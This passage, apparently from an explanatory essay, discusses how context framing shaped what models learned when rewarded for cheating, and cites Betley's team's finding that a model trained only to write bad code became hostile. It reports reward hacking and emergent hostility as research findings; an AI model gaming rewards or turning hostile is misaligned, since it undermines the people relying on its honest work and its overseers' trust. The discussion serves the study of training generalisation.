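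The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the context presented cheating as betrayal or as following the rules of an exercise. This supports the idea that existing concepts guide how training generalises. It is less reassuring about which concept training will select, since Betley's team trained their model only to write bad code, yet it became hostile.
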